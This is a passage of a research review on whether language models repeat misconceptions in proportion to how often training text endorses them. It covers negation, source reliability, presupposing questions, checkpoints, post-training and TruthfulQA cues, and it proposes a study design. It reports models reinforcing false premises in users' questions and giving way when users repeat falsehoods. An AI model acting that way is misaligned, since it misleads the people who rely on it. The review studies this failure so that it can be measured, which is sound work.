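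negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not").

The ratio was close to 1, so the models gave "Copperton" almost the same probability with or without "not" in the sentence. They had learned that the names go together but little about how they are related.

Other models learned the same facts from puzzles. A puzzle might say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and that the capital of France is green. France then appears with each wrong city as often as with the right one, so a model can't infer the answer from co-occurrence alone. These models did distinguish "is" from "is not". Llama 3 8B also got 98.8% of multiple-choice questions right after this training, compared with 58.2% after training on the plain statements. By analogy, an article that discusses both 10% and 100% and explains which is right might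 teach a model more than a flat denial would, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train models on denials.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models know what is not true. They used 4,000 combinations of everyday concepts, half of them true and half false. For each combination, they asked each model to answer a yes-or-no question and to write a correct sentence from keywords. Given "lion, located at, ocean", for example, the model should write that lions don't live in the ocean. The table gives the percentage of correct responses when the prompt included ten worked examples.

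| Model | False combinations, yes-or-no question | False combinations, written sentence | True combinations, written sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (3B) | 80.2 | 19.8 | 96.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 84.7 | 61.4 | 88.9 |
| ChatGPT | 85.7 | 78.4 | 90.4 |

The models often answered "no" to the question but then wrote the false sentence. The original GPT-3 was an exception. With ten examples, it wrote too many negations instead of too few.

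Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to what people write. They cite an estimate that 23% to 30% of sentences in general text contain negation, but people rarely write things like "lions don't live in the ocean". Questions followed by "no" are common, which would explain why the models did better with questions. When the researchers gave InstructGPT the question instead of the keywords, its sentences became nearly as accurate as its yes-or-no answers.

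Word associations also seemed to matter. The three best models did worst on false combinations whose words most often appear together in Wikipedia and a collection of common-sense statements. Given "worm" and "bird", models tended to write that worms can eat birds. Adding more negative examples to the prompt reduced the errors. This fits the explanation, but the researchers changed only the prompt, not the training data.

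People rarely write that lions don't live in the ocean, but they do write that famous misconceptions are false. A model's training data probably contains many denials that we use only 10% of our brains, often in answer to a question. The shortage of negative statements should therefore be a smaller problem for famous misconceptions than for false claims that nobody has denied.

Some recent base models still have trouble with negation. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked open models, including OLMo 2, whether negated statements about geography were true. Several base models did poorly, and post-training fixed their answers. Yet simple classifiers using the base models' internal activations could tell the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. This doesn't prove that the models had processed the "not", because a classifier that sees only negated sentences can succeed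 by detecting whether a city and a country belong together and reversing the result.

All of these tests put the negation in the prompt. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) put it in the training text in a small experiment reported in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a model on statements that a made-up name "is" or "is not" a certain famous person. When they asked who the name referred to, the model had learned more from the "is" statements. When they asked about the person's life, such as which country the person lived in, the "is" statements had no advantage. Either the model ignored the "not" in this case or it learned too little from both kinds of statement for a difference to show.

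### Warnings before and after a claim

In their main experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random strings of letters as tags to mark statements as reliable or unreliable. They replaced the names of famous people with aliases and fine-tuned a Pythia model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each with one of two tags. The training text also included questions and answers about each alias. The answers always agreed with definitions that had one tag and always contradicted definitions that had the other.

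The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, this time without questions. When later asked about these aliases, the model used the definitions with the reliable tag more often, even though it had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. A model can therefore memorize two statements equally well and still rely on one more than the other.

The differences were small, and the model did not fully disregard the unreliable tag. In the first stage, its answers were slightly worse with a contradicted definition than with no definition. The researchers suggest that the model associated the names just because they appeared together. Debunking text could slightly strengthen a myth in the same way.

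The tag affected learning only when the famous person's name came after both the tag and the alias. This suggests that "It is a myth that we use 10% of our brains" is a safer sentence to train on than "We use 10% of our brains, but this is false", because the warning comes before the number. The comparison is loose, since a tag is much simpler than an English sentence and the researchers reordered the whole definition, not just the tag.

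This evidence suggests that the effect of debunking mentions depends on the test. For a yes-or-no question, b₂ should be negative, because many debunking pages contain the same question followed by "no". For a sentence the model must complete, such as "Humans use only", b₂ could be close to zero or even positive. Either way, a debunking mention probably reduces endorsement by less than an endorsing mention increases it, because it also trains the model on some of the same words. The endorsing share treats the two as equal and opposite, so it may overstate how much debunking helps.

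### Reliable and unreliable writers

The effect of a mention may also depend on who wrote it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, argue that a model doesn't simply give the most frequent statement. In their account, writers who are right about one subject tend to be right about others and to have similar styles. A model can learn to recognize and imitate such a group, which they call a truthful persona.

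They tested this by training small models from scratch on arithmetic equations, each beginning with the name of its invented writer. Each symbol had a correct meaning, such as addition, and an incorrect one, such as subtraction. Some writers used the correct meanings at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%.

The researchers then paired writers with a symbol they had never used in training. The model favoured the correct meaning for a reliable writer and the incorrect one for an unreliable writer. Both answers came from the same model and corpus, so the overall frequency of each meaning could not have predicted both. The pattern disappeared in another version of the corpus, where writers were reliable about different symbols and didn't form a consistent group.

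In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others. By their own grading, the share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 7%. The test questions were about facts unrelated to the training examples, so the model must have learned a general way of answering.

That general way of answering might be a tendency to say "no" rather than a truthful persona. Many TruthfulQA questions have a false premise, and the researchers acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. On 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, the same fine-tuning raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though training on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

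Frequency matching can allow for different writers if the model first judges what kind of text it is continuing:

probability of the myth = sum over text types of P(text type | question) × endorsing share in that type.

Suppose self-help pages contain 900 mentions that endorse a myth and 100 that debunk it, while reference works contain 20 that endorse it and 180 that debunk it. Overall, 920 of the 1,200 mentions, or 77%, endorse the myth. But if the model treats the question as 80% likely to come from a reference work and 20% likely to come from a self-help page, it will give the myth a probability of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 26%, even though the counts are the same.

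### Formal style and agreement with the majority

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether writing style matters when the number of mentions is equal. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birthplaces and employers. Each set appeared in five short biographies, and the two sets were written in different styles. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the biographies and measured how often it gave the first set's facts a higher probability than the second's. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

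| Style of the first version | Style of the second version | First version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

The results differed widely between kinds of fact. The model preferred the newspaper's version to the novel's for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. When the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, the preference was strongest for university subjects instead. But the average preference barely changed, so the model wasn't just favouring whichever biography resembled the test.

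Li and colleagues suggest that models favour formal text because its claims usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they began some biographies with the name of an invented newspaper. For one group of people, they added neutral biographies that supported one newspaper more often than the other. They then checked which newspaper the model followed on a second group of people, for whom it had only one biography from each newspaper. When the newspapers had equal support, the model showed almost no preference. The more uneven the support, the more it favoured the newspaper that had agreed with the majority.

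The same method could change the preference for real styles. Giving newspapers and novels equal support removed the preference for newspapers, and supporting the novels' version nine times out of ten reversed it.

A style thus gains influence when it agrees with other text, whether or not that text is right. If most of the nutrition writing in a corpus repeated the same myths, a model could learn to give more weight to the sites that repeat them. The study used fictional people and fine-tuning, so the effect in pretraining could be larger or smaller. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

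### True statements near other true statements

A model might also infer whether a claim is true from the claims around it, without any clues from style. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones.

Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. However, the labels seem to record whether the article presents an event as having happened. For example, the signing would count as false in the true sentence "The company did not sign the deal". The result may therefore show that denials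 cluster, rather than errors. That is still relevant to debunking, because a page that rejects one brain myth will often reject several.

The researchers also worked out how much a model gains from tracking truth. In their artificial corpus, each example contains two facts, and either both are correct or both have random answers. After reading the first fact, a model can predict the second better if it has worked out which kind of example it is reading. With many possible answers, the average saving in bits is

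−r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r),

where r is the share of examples that are correct. The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, small models learned to separate correct examples from incorrect ones. They memorized the individual facts within about 1,000 batches of training text but needed about 7,500 to learn this distinction.

In this corpus, the most frequent answer for each subject counts as true. A misconception that most writers endorse would therefore count as true, and nothing in the corpus would train the model to treat it as doubtful.

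The researchers found, as the theory predicts, that Llama 3 8B was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a factual sentence correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. If training works in a similar way, a mention of the 10% myth on a page about telepathy and healing crystals may mostly teach a model what such pages contain. The same mention among correct statements in a biology worksheet could do more to make the model repeat the myth when asked an ordinary question.

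### The case for simple counts

Citing more reliable sources made almost no difference in a study of a much larger model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on generated documents that presented a false claim as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. The model accepted the claims about equally often when they rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Consistent documents that stated the claim directly made the model more likely to accept it than realistic documents did.

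The researchers tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the model usually began to accept a claim between 2,000 and 10,000. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using more distinct ones. For one implausible claim, acceptance was 80% with 40,000 documents used once each, but 50% with 2,000 documents used many times. A count of mentions should therefore include repeated copies of a page, but perhaps give them less weight than the same number of different pages.

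These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Li and colleagues. All the generated documents in a training run supported the same claim, so no run included a respected source contradicting an obscure one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, texts in two different styles made conflicting claims, which is closer to what happens with a misconception that some writers endorse and others debunk.

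Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models prompts containing conflicting information from different sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. The experiment doesn't show whether repetition in training data has the same effect.

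Another argument for simple counts is that they differ between claims by much more than any plausible weighting for style would change them. In Jia and colleagues' Dolma counts, the most endorsed medical claim had nearly 400 times as many endorsing documents as the least endorsed. Counting each newspaper article as 1.5 social media posts would hardly change how the claims rank.

### Adding weights to the counts

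The same weight could matter more for the endorsing share. Suppose two myths each have 500 endorsing and 500 debunking mentions, and a newspaper mention has 1.5 times the effect of a social media post.

| Myth | Endorsing mentions | Debunking mentions | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 500 social media posts | 500 newspaper articles | 50% | 40% |
| N | 500 newspaper articles | 500 social media posts | 50% | 60% |

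The weighted share of M is 500 / (500 + 750), or 40%, and that of N is 750 / (750 + 500), or 60%. A model that always gives the more probable answer would reject M and repeat N, although their counts are the same.

Choosing the weights is difficult. Li and colleagues found a preference of about 60% for newspapers, but this can't be converted directly into a weight because it measures how often one version won, not by how much. A regression could estimate a separate weight for every kind of website, but with 100 or 150 myths it would mostly fit noise. Using two or three broad groups of websites would be safer. The researcher could estimate the groups' weights from ordinary facts on which they disagree, then fix those weights before looking at any answers about misconceptions.

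Debunking mentions may need to be divided further by whether they state the correct answer and whether the warning comes before the claim. A labeller who is already reading the passages for stance could record both with little extra work. These extra labels are worth keeping only if they improve predictions for held-out myths.

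## How the question, the model's size and later training change endorsement

Researchers get one set of counts for each corpus, however carefully they weight the mentions of a myth. Models trained on the same corpus can still give different answers about the myth, depending on the question's wording, the model's size, the stage of training at which it is tested, and any post-training.

### Questions that presuppose a falsehood

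In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model trained from scratch mostly on Italian and English text. They presented 25 falsehoods to it in five ways each. One version included the falsehood in a question about something else, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France. The other four stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth.

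| How the prompt presented the falsehood | Facts on which the model gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Presupposed it | 18 of 25 |
| Said that everyone agrees on it | 4 of 25 |
| Cited an invented source | 3 of 25 |
| Stated it as a premise | 3 of 25 |
| Asked a leading question | 1 of 25 |

The training data was the same for every row, so no corpus count could predict both the 18 and the 1. The model also seems to have learned the right answers. When the researchers translated its internal activity into words, the correct word was among the top ten candidates in all 18 cases. Across all five versions, there were 25 such errors. Removing the part of the activity that stood for the false word corrected 11 of them, while removing a random part of the same size corrected none.

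The questions differed in what they asked for as well as in how they presented the falsehood. A question about a city's population is less likely to prompt a mention of capitals than one that asks for the capital. Hardly anyone believes that London is the capital of France, so these falsehoods must have come from the prompts rather than the model's training text.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, used 216 false claims that circulate, taken from chatbot conversations and social media. They had GPT-4 write five types of question about each claim. Some asked directly whether the claim was true. Others assumed it was, for example by asking how far from a 5G tower one should live to avoid radiation, or how schools should plan for children's energy levels on high-sugar days like Halloween. Another model graded the answers, and its grades on a sample of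 70 correlated at 0.92 with those of two people.

Presupposing questions were the hardest, and models reinforced the false claim in about 60% of their answers to them. Over all the questions with hidden misinformation, Llama 3.1 70B reinforced it 57% of the time, GPT-4 37% and OpenAI's o1 26%. Yet Llama 3.1 70B got 81.8% of multiple-choice questions right when asked whether the claims were true. (That test included true claims too, so 81.8% isn't the share of falsehoods it rejected.)

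Guo and colleagues measured how uncertain three models were about each claim and found that models handled hidden versions of a claim worse when they were more uncertain about it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation was −0.55. If debunking text makes a model more certain that a claim is false, the amount of that text in training data could indirectly predict answers to questions that presuppose the claim. But most models reinforced more than 70% of hidden claims from 2025. Most of those claims appeared after the models' training data ended, so their endorsing counts are close to zero, and the misconception came from the user's question.

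How strongly a question presupposes a false claim also affects whether models endorse it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* tested several models at five levels of presupposition strength, from 0 to 4. The table gives the accuracy of two of these models on false claims.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, reasoning off | 72.7% | 47.9% | 15.5% |
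| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 78.8% | 63.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning off | 74.7% | 61.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning on | 80.0% | 69.5% | 55.2% |

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) shows that letting Qwen reason before answering raised its accuracy by about 5 points at level 0 and by 19 at level 4. Reasoning therefore also changes the answers while the training text stays the same.

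In a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter rested on a false presupposition. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that models answered these as fluently as the others. Asking about the premise directly helped less than it did with Minerva. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound premises an average soundness score of 0.93 and false ones 0.84. False premises from real users are presumably much harder to spot than a misplaced capital.

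### Model size and the choice of checkpoint

Developers often train several sizes of a model on the same corpus, and these models can give different answers about a myth even though the share of training text endorsing it is the same. The evidence on the effect of size is mixed. Larger models were less truthful on TruthfulQA in 2021, but Guo and colleagues found that larger versions of three recent post-trained models generally handled hidden misinformation better.

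A single model can also change its answers as it trains. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tested whether the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 tracked what is true or what sounds true at different points in pretraining. Each prompt gave obvious claims labelled "True" or "False" and then an unlabelled claim, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two labels. The unlabelled claims included 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and 277 misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that labels claims by how true they sound will get both kinds wrong.

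Accuracy on this test rose and fell through pretraining, as it did for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus, another open-corpus model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* charts these results for each size without giving averages, but it reports exact figures for a related test. The prompt in that test contains simple additions and subtractions whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model has to solve the next problem instead of continuing the sequence. The larger Olmo 3 got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

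Across all the tests, the larger model gave the intended answer more often. The smaller one either improved more slowly and erratically or never improved. On a letter-counting test, it stayed near 0% throughout. The larger model's advantage disappeared when the researchers compared the two sizes after equal amounts of computation, so it came partly from the extra computation a larger model uses for each token.

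Misconception counts can't explain swings this fast. Between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens, the model trained on 20 billion new tokens, less than 1% of what it had already trained on. If a myth had 50,000 mentions spread evenly through 5.9 trillion tokens, the model would have encountered about 18,400 of them by the first checkpoint and only 170 more by the second. If 40% of the earlier mentions endorsed the myth and all 170 new ones did too, the endorsing share would rise only to 40.5%. The real change would be smaller because the corpus is randomly shuffled.

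The researchers ruled out several other explanations for the swings. General noise was unlikely to be the cause, because the models' scores on ten ordinary benchmarks were stable. A single further training step hardly changed the answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings on the sequence tests but didn't remove them. The researchers suspect that two ways of answering compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training favours one or the other. In a small experiment on the arithmetic test, they could shift the model towards either way of answering by choosing which pretraining text to train it on next. The composition of the text may therefore matter a great deal, but counting mentions of a myth wouldn't capture this effect.

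The truth test is an ambiguous measure of whether a model endorses misconceptions. In the labelled examples, the statements that sound true are the ones that are true, so the labels fit a rule based on truth and a rule based on what sounds true equally well. A swing in the results may mean only that the model inferred a different rule from the examples, not that it would have answered a plain question about frogs differently.

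The swings would affect a study of one checkpoint differently depending on how they work. If all misconceptions rise and fall together, the study will get the average rate of endorsement wrong but may still rank the myths correctly. If each myth moves separately, the correlation with the counts will look too weak:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(stable share of the variance in endorsement).

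If the true correlation is 0.5 and half of the variance between myths is specific to the checkpoint, the study would find a correlation of about 0.35. Averaging each myth's score over ten checkpoints would raise this to about 0.48, if the fluctuations at different checkpoints are independent. The paper has some evidence that scores move separately, since checkpoints that did well on one dataset often did badly on another, although scores on different wordings of the same dataset moved together.

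A third possibility matters more for the frequency question. When a model's answers track what sounds true, they may closely follow how often the training data endorses a claim, because claims that sound right are probably repeated more. The same model's answers may follow those counts much less at a checkpoint where they track what is true. The strength of the frequency effect would then depend on the checkpoint, and two careful studies of the same model could get different results.

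### What post-training may hide

No published study seems to have compared the base and post-trained versions of an open-corpus model on common misconceptions, but researchers have made similar comparisons on other subjects. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several sizes of OLMo 2 across stages of post-training, using stories about characters who hold true or false beliefs. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo models after each stage to study how confident they said they were, using questions that included all 817 from TruthfulQA. Either design would work for misconceptions with little change.

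The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which different developers post-trained from the same base model. Tulu 3's post-training included questions with false premises, and it was over 12% better than Llama 3.1 at detecting and correcting hidden falsehoods. Each misconception appeared equally often in both models' pretraining data, so the difference must come from post-training.

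Post-training could hide a frequency effect without removing it. In the invented example below, the base model gives each myth a probability equal to its endorsing share, as frequency matching predicts. In the third column, post-training lowers the log odds of every myth by 3. In the fourth, it lowers the log odds of Q and R by 4 and leaves the others unchanged, perhaps because the developers had heard only of those two.

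| Myth (invented) | Base model | All myths lowered equally | Only Q and R lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 80% | 17% | 7% |
| R | 60% | 7% | 3% |
| S | 40% | 3% | 40% |
| T | 20% | 1% | 20% |

If the base model always gave the more probable answer, it would repeat Q and R. After the equal reduction it would repeat none of the myths, so a researcher who looked only at its answers would see no effect of frequency. The probabilities would still show the effect, because the difference in log odds between Q and T stays at 2.8. After the targeted reduction, the two myths with the highest endorsing shares have the lowest probabilities, so a study of that model would find a negative correlation, even though the base model matched the frequencies perfectly.

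Some evidence suggests that post-training leaves much of a model's knowledge in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the internal activity of base and post-trained models. The two kinds of model stored facts in largely the same locations and distinguished true from false statements in similar ways, but they differed in the activity connected with refusing requests. These findings are consistent with post-training mostly changing how a model uses its knowledge, though they don't show that any particular myth survives.

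The fourth column resembles a guess in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) that training targets specific, explicit beliefs more than a general conspiratorial outlook. The researchers gave conspiracy questionnaires to four models with public weights, which rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The average was 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public and 2.2 for statements about UFOs. One of the four, a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards, agreed more strongly with the conspiracy items, which also suggests that the safeguards were suppressing some agreement.

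But the study didn't include base models or count any training text. Many of the general statements also aren't clearly false. One is that politicians usually don't reveal the true motives for their decisions. People in an earlier survey agreed with it slightly more than the models did. The gap between 3.8 and 2.2 may therefore have little to do with misconceptions.

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, did compare base models with their tuned versions, in four pairs. They measured something different from endorsement of a myth learned in training:

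susceptibility = questions on which the model adopts a supplied falsehood / questions it first answered correctly.

In one experiment, a paragraph of misinformation appeared in either the user's part of the conversation or the assistant's. All four base models were most susceptible when it was in the assistant's part. After tuning, three of the four were most susceptible when it came from the user, which helps to explain why questions that presuppose a falsehood are so effective at misleading chatbots. The experiment doesn't test the effect of frequency, because its measure leaves out every question the model initially got wrong, and a learned misconception would show up in those questions.

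### How often models of 2026 endorse false claims

The figures published in 2026 mostly concern news stories and obvious falsehoods. None of them measures how often the year's leading models endorse old misconceptions from a standard list. The closest figures come from the 2025 study of 50 psychological myths, in which four models endorsed between 8% and 24% of the myths.

In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, on ten false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), compared with 35% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard used neutral questions, leading questions and malicious prompts designed to get around safeguards,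 so the overall rate is probably higher than neutral questions alone would produce. Axios also reports that in 2024 most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics. A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a false claim, so part of the rise from 18% to 35% may be due to chatbots answering more of these questions.

Later tests found lower rates, but they measured different things. Huo (August 2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Hedrih (November 2026) described in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* a study in which users kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their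 responses, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it.

Health is the closest of these subjects to traditional misconceptions, but the figures are older. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes a February 2025 test of five chatbots on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. An answer could also be "problematic" without endorsing a misconception. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel published their autism study in January 2026, but the models included GPT-4, which was almost three years old by then.

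Leading models of 2026 probably reject most famous myths when someone asks about them directly. This is an inference from the 2025 results and models' general improvement since then. If so, their generated answers will vary too little for a frequency study to explain, and probabilities from base models will be much more useful. Many chatbots can also search the web, so their answers may depend on pages that aren't in any training corpus.

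### Surface cues in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA may offer a set of misconceptions with scores for many models. A new version, released in 2025, pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a program could tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones without seeing the questions or knowing anything about the subjects.

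Their program used six features of an answer: the number of negations, whether it starts with one, how much it hedges, its word count, and the average length and variety of its words. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the main cue, and accuracy fell to 58.2% without the two negation features. The word "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones, and "no" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones.

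The researchers acknowledge that some of this is unavoidable, because the right response to a misconception is often "no". It is still a problem for scoring, because a model that prefers negative answers would appear to reject many misconceptions, whatever its training text contained.

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem, leaving 476 of the 790. The program's accuracy on these was 52.2%. They also wrote 131 new pairs to test whether the cues affect what a classifier learns. In these pairs, the false answer had the negations and hedging, and the true one was a plain statement. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the full TruthfulQA picked the true answer only 26.7% of the time. Training it on the cleaned set instead raised this to 45.0%, still slightly below chance.

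These results show how much the cues could inflate a score, but they don't measure how much they have inflated any particular model's score. Cleaning also only modestly changed the ranking of 14 models. The rank correlation between the cleaned set and the full one was 0.915. Random sets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full set, and 8% of them fell below 0.915.

The cleaned set is a problem for a frequency study because it loses most of the questions on some subjects. It keeps 78 of 100 questions in the "Misconceptions" category, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 3 of 16 about nutrition. These subjects may well have unusual mixes of endorsing and debunking text. Rewriting the answers so that the true and false ones are equally long and equally negative would keep the questions, but someone would have to check that the true answers are still true and the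 false ones still false.

### Choosing questions, checkpoints and scores

A study could ask about the 10% brain myth in at least four ways.

| Question | What the answer mainly measures |
|---|---|
| What percentage of the brain do humans use? | Which answer the model recalls |
| Do humans use only 10% of their brains? | Whether it rejects the myth, plus any habit of saying "no" |
| Do humans use nearly all of their brains? | Whether it accepts the correct answer, despite any such habit |
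| How can I start using the other 90% of my brain? | Whether it corrects a user who hasn't asked |

The first question is the best test of frequency matching because the myth and the correct answer compete directly and the prompt contains neither. The last is worth including as a separate outcome because people ask such questions, but it measures how readily the model corrects people as much as what it learned. Every myth should appear in every form. If researchers asked directly about health myths but used questions that presupposed history myths, an effect of wording could look like an effect of frequency.

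The two yes-or-no questions are most useful together. A constant preference for "no" lowers the log odds of "yes" equally in both, so subtracting one from the other cancels it:

endorsement score = (log odds of "yes" to the myth − log odds of "yes" to the correct answer) / 2.

For example, suppose the log odds of "yes" are −2 for the myth and −1 for the correct answer. When asked about the myth, the model gives "yes" a probability of only 12%, which on its own looks like a firm rejection. But it gives "yes" only 27% when asked about the correct answer. The combined score is −0.5, equivalent to a probability of 38%, so the model leans only slightly against the myth.

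Ten well-spaced checkpoints from the later part of pretraining would be a reasonable choice for each of two model sizes. Researchers should average the scores from the ten checkpoints, not the models' weights, and also report the correlation between scores and counts at each checkpoint, in case the frequency effect comes and goes. They don't need to recount the corpus for each checkpoint, because in a shuffled corpus a myth's endorsing share stays about the same and its counts grow in proportion to the tokens read.

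The study would have 12,000 scores from 150 myths, four questions, ten checkpoints and two model sizes. Treating those scores as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are, because there would still be only 150 myths. One solution is to calculate the margins of error by resampling whole myths, keeping all 80 scores for each myth together.

Researchers should then ask the model the same questions after each stage of post-training, recording refusals separately from rejections of the myth and saving the probabilities as well as the generated answers. If the answers become all correct but the log odds still rise with the endorsing share, post-training has hidden the frequency effect. If the log odds no longer vary with the share either, post-training has probably removed the effect, at least for those questions.
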